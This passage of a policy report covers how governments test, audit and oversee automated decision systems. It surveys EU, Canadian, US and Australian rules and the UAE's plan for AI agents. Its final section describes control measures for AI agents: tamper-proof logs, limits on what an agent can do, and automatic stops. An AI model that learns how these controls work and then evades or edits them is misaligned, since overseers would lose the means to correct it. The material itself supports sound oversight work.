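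Delay can harm people too. Suppose an agency makes 200,000 decisions a year, its officials get 5% of them wrong and new software would get 3% wrong. Waiting six months for approval would lead to about 2,000 extra mistakes. The agency could use some of that time to run the software alongside its officials without acting on the results, and the approving body could work to a deadline. But the delay would still do some harm, which opponents of automation seldom take into account.

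Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Das and colleagues warn that transparency measures can turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise". An agency may write its justification after signing the contract, and councillors may approve a 90-page document without reading it. Elected politicians may also want the faulty system, as Australia's government did when it made Robodebt a budget measure. A vote therefore can't replace a legal check or a test that the software could fail to pass.

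It helps if an agency sets the pass mark before it tests a tool. It might announce, for example, that it will not use a tool that refuses more than 2% of eligible claimants in any age group. If the tool refuses 4% of eligible claimants over 60, the agency will have to fix it, drop it or explain publicly why it has changed its mind.

### From legal authority to a limited launch

Checking whether the law allows the system costs the least and should come first, because the result can end the project. A lawyer has to compare the statute with each calculation the program will make. In 2014, government lawyers advised that the averaging later used in Robodebt did not fit the law. A rule requiring a favourable legal opinion before launch might have stopped it. The check also has to be repeated whenever the law changes, as it did when "must" became "may" in the law for Australian jobseekers.

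An impact assessment then sets out who might be harmed, how badly, and whether anyone could undo the damage. It is most useful while the agency can still change the design. If the invented council had assessed its rule of cutting bookings below 80% occupancy, it might have noticed that some villages have only one care home, and exempted those homes.

Next, the agency can run the software on past cases and compare its answers with what officials decided. The old decisions contain officials' mistakes, and some may rest on rules that have since changed, so experienced staff should decide a sample again under current law. The developers should not have used any of the test cases to build the system. The agency needs to test an AI agent on a copy of its computer systems so that, for example, a letter sent during the test reaches nobody.

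Many later checks depend on the contract with the supplier. It should give the agency the right to test the software, keep the logs, and show both to auditors and courts. It should also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, because an update can invalidate earlier test results even if the product keeps its name. Without these terms, a public body could end up like the Houston school district, which could not check the scores it used to judge its teachers.

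Even a well-tested system should first be used on a small share of cases. If a fault harms 2% of claimants and the agency makes 50,000 decisions in the first three months, a full launch would harm 1,000 people. Starting with a random 5% of cases would harm about 50. The cases should be chosen at random because a pilot in the best-run office, or among volunteers, may miss problems that appear everywhere else. Amsterdam gave Smart Check a limited launch of three months and stopped because of the results.

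### What 300 correct decisions prove

Agencies usually check a sample of decisions, so finding no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. Suppose auditors choose 300 decisions at random and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When a random sample contains no errors, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases checked.

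For an agency that makes 200,000 decisions a year, an error rate of 1% means 2,000 wrong decisions. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the sample can't show this. To lower the limit to 200 errors, the auditors would need to check about 3,000 decisions and again find nothing wrong.

This calculation assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they notice only 60% of them, a sample of 300 with no detected errors is consistent with an error rate of nearly 1.7%, or about 3,300 wrong decisions. The auditors therefore need the full file, including any evidence that the software ignored.

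Random samples are particularly likely to miss rare, severe errors. If the software always miscalculates care for people with one medical condition, and 100 of the 200,000 decisions concern such people, a random sample of 300 has an 86% chance of including none of those decisions. The auditors would need to check about 6,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

A targeted test is much cheaper. Staff could write 20 fictional applications from people with that condition, vary the other details and see what the software does. They could do the same for people with no fixed address, people whose names are spelt differently in two databases, and others whose applications caseworkers know are difficult to process. A targeted test can't estimate the overall error rate, so an agency needs both kinds of test.

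Such a test might have caught errors in Arkansas, where the state replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm for deciding how much home care disabled people would get. According to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, people in Arkansas and Idaho, which made a similar change, lost 20–50% of their care. A legal challenge in Arkansas revealed that the software mishandled cerebral palsy and had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours. Any home care worker could have suggested cerebral palsy as a test case.

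### Watching a system in use

After the launch, an agency should compare results across groups as well as track the average. If its refusal rate rises from 10% to 11%, refusals may have risen slightly for everyone or doubled among the tenth of applicants who are self-employed. It also needs to record how often appeals succeed in each group, since a higher refusal rate may have a good explanation but a high rate of successful appeals suggests mistakes.

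An independent audit lets people with no stake in a system's success examine it, but much depends on who decides whether an audit is necessary. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Because employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their software, the other 373 had not necessarily broken it, and an outsider could not tell which of them had. Enforcement was also weak. In 2025 state auditors re-examined 32 companies and found at least 17 possible breaches, where the city had found only one.

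Incident reporting covers faults found between audits. Staff need to know what to report, including near misses, such as a false debt that an official notices just before the letter goes out. Reports should go to someone who can stop the system. It would be reasonable to pause automated refusals after, say, three similar errors in a week, because the program has probably made the same mistake in other cases.

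Stopping the system is realistic only if the agency can work without it. An agency that makes 200,000 decisions a year makes about 800 each working day. At 12 minutes each, it would need 23 officials to make them by hand. If those officials have left, or haven't decided a case themselves for three years, a manual fallback won't work in practice. The agency could retain a smaller team for urgent cases and keep paying existing claimants until the system is working again. It should practise working this way for a day or two each year.

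When an agency finds a fault, it has to put things right for everyone affected. If the same error left 2,000 people underpaid and 5% of them appealed, correcting only the appealed cases would leave 1,900 people underpaid. The agency should use its logs to find them all, recalculate what they were owed and pay the shortfall without waiting for claims. Recalculation isn't enough for some losses, such as those of a man who went without home care for six months. He can't use those hours now, so he may need compensation.

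### What four regimes require

Rules on institutional oversight differ in who must carry out the checks and in who can object if nobody does.

| Regime | Main checks before use | Who enforces them | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | National market surveillance authorities | Main duties start in December 2027 |
| Canada's directive | Impact assessment, with stricter rules at higher levels | The Treasury Board, within government | In force |
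| US rules for high-impact AI | Testing and an impact assessment | Each agency's chief AI officer and the budget office | Compliance deadline passed in April 2026 |
| Kate Chaney's bill in Australia | Risk assessment and limits on automating discretion | Commonwealth Ombudsman | Introduced in September 2026 |

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, classes many systems that affect access to public services, education and asylum as high-risk. *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* (Kastanas and Pavlidis, 2025) explains that public bodies using high-risk systems must monitor them, make sure the input data are relevant and representative, report serious incidents and suspend use when necessary. Under Article 27, they must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, before they start using a system.

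These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses that matter most to public bodies, which the Act lists in Annex III. Systems already in service by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly in the meantime. Technical standards and national enforcement bodies weren't ready in time, which suggests that such duties are hard to put into practice. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates apply regardless of when the standards appear.

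The start date of the right to an explanation is less clear. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives it as 2 August 2026. The right lets people ask a public body for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it isn't limited to solely automated decisions. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An agency could therefore argue that the right exists but doesn't apply to any system until then.

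National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), although enforcement can't begin in a country until its authority exists. Each country also decides how far its public bodies can be fined. Equality bodies and similar watchdogs can get an agency's documents through the market surveillance authority, so they can investigate without a complaint from someone who already suspects the software.

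The Act also has gaps. Kastanas and Pavlidis point out that a listed use can be excluded from the high-risk category if it poses little danger, but an unlisted use isn't added simply because it does serious harm. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt, which applied a formula that people had written. One of the 2026 changes should help with monitoring by letting agencies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, where strictly necessary and subject to safeguards.

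Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers simple formulas as well as AI. A department answers a questionnaire about the system, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels, from Level I, where effects are minor and easily reversed, to Level IV, where they are very serious and irreversible. Software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Systems at Level II and above need expert review, and a Level IV system also needs the approval of the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees government spending and management.

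Tying the checks to the level of harm keeps them affordable, but the department fills in the risk questionnaire itself. If it reports enough precautions, the system's risk score falls by 15%. This reduction can move a system that scores 54% from Level III, which begins at 51%, to Level II, which doesn't require a person to make the final decision. The reduction rewards good precautions but also gives departments a reason to describe them generously.

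Evidence of compliance in Canada is patchy. In April 2024 a register by the researcher Joanna Redden and her colleagues listed 303 automated tools in Canadian government, while the federal list contained only 18 impact assessments. Many of the tools needed no assessment, because the directive covers only newer federal systems that contribute to administrative decisions. Canada's later national register should make gaps easier to find, because an auditor could pick out the systems that influence decisions and ask each department for its assessment.

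The US rules come from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. The definition includes effects on organisations, so it might cover some decisions about grants and contracts. Agencies must test a high-impact system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply and must stop using systems that do not meet these requirements.

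However, an agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements, and a new administration can replace the memorandum, as the current administration replaced its predecessor's. The record under earlier rules was poor. In 2022, Lawrence, Cui and Ho could confirm from public sources fewer than 40% of the steps required by two presidential orders and a statute on AI. Agencies may have done more than they published, but the public had no way to know.

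Australia's government-wide framework is still a plan. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a more definite proposal on 7 September 2026. According to *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, the bill would require risk assessments, explanations and a public register. People would have to be able to override high-risk systems, and the Ombudsman could audit agencies. OPAX labels the summary machine-written and warns that it may contain errors.

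Chaney's bill would also prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. This could have stopped the automatic cancellation of jobseekers' payments, but that depends largely on the exceptions, since other Australian laws now expressly allow computers to make such judgements. The bill's best feature may be that someone outside the agencies would enforce it, because the employment department's missing safeguards framework suggests that a legal duty is not enough if nobody checks whether agencies meet it.

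### The Emirati plan

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that half of its federal government's sectors, services and operations would run on AI agents within two years, a target that would test all of these checks. The official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, described the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making".

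The UAE government argues that agents will make services cheaper, faster and more responsive. Mira, an assistant due in March 2027, will let people ask for services in their own language and words. It will begin with work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). Delays matter because someone without a work permit may be unable to start a job. The government has 20 years of experience with digital services and plans to train 80,000 employees and introduce the agents in phases.

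Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the UAE's plan reckless. They argue that one faulty agent can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, that a long chain of automated steps hides the cause, and that people then have to prove their innocence. Their examples from the Netherlands, Australia and the United States each involved one system in one agency, whereas the UAE wants to change half of its government at once. But none of those systems was an AI agent, and the UAE could avoid some of the same mistakes through better design.

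The plan's risk depends on what "half" means. The first four agents work on procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support, and Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes them mostly as help for staff. A later part of the project follows the principle "human leads, AI enables", according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project*. Mohamed Roushdy, a technology executive quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, thinks the target is achievable if it includes services where AI only assists, especially simple ones with many users. He sees trust and accountability as obstacles to full autonomy in complex decisions. The government could therefore meet its target while automating few decisions.

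Some of the checks are in place or planned. The first phase surveyed and assessed existing services and set priorities, according to *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026), from the state news agency WAM. In November the cabinet added a section on buying AI to the government's financial rules. It also approved FedAI, a shared platform with a single secure gateway for the agents. The gateway could make it easier to keep uniform logs and to shut down a faulty agent everywhere, but if it failed, many services might be interrupted at once.

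Monitoring is the weak point. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* explains that a team under each minister or agency head will introduce the agents, set the targets and choose the indicators. The government will also judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the technology, so a minister who pauses an agent because it refuses too many valid applications will look slower than one who doesn't investigate. The cabinet's announcements don't mention an independent audit or a comparison of errors between groups, such as speakers of different languages. The UAE also has no close equivalent to Green's second stage, because the federal legislature is advisory and voters choose only half of its members.

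The published targets need better definitions too. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports that the strategy aims to at least halve the time government operations take and to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's output by 90%. Accuracy can't rise by 90% if 95% of decisions are already right. The target might mean removing 90% of the errors, which would cut a 5% error rate to 0.5%. Each ministry would need to measure its officials' current error rate before it could claim success.

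### Control without a reviewer for each case

If an agent handles thousands of applications a day, logs have to replace some of what officials once remembered or wrote down. For each case, the log should record the data as they stood at the time, the version of the model, its instructions, every search or change it made and the rule behind the result. The agent must not be able to edit this record, and the model's own account of its reasoning cannot replace it. An investigator can use the log to trace a mistake through a long chain of steps, so the loss of the causal trail that Ramos and Stojmenova Duh fear is avoidable.

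Public bodies also need to keep logs long enough for appeals and audits. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires those using high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months. Six months is too short if people can appeal after a year, or if an auditor discovers in 2029 that a fault began in 2027.

A log helps only after something has happened, so an agent also needs limits on what it can do. It might be allowed to renew permits but not refuse them, or to make payments only up to a fixed sum. An automatic stop can limit the damage from a sudden fault. If an agent handles 1,000 renewals a day and normally finds 30 that fail the conditions, the agency could make it stop for the day when it finds 50, which would very rarely happen by chance. A fault that affects only five people a day would not trigger this stop, which is another reason for targeted tests.

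The last safeguard is to make decisions easy to reverse, which depends on their effects outside the computer. An official can restore a cancelled residence permit in a minute, but that does not restore a job the holder lost in the meantime. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh imagine a migrant worker whose renewal fails because the system can't read his employer's documents. If the old permit stayed valid until a person had considered his reply, the mistake would lead to a phone call and some worry. The rule would also return the burden of proof to the government, which would have to establish its case before he lost anything.

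Some decisions can't wait or be undone, such as removing a child from home or deporting someone. An agent may gather the records, but a person should make the decision. The UAE promises something close to this. The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026), a favourable account of the plan, reports that officials will keep judgement over "consequential matters". The government is already working on ways to classify tasks. If it published its list of consequential decisions before Mira starts issuing work permits in March, people would know when to expect an official to look at their case.
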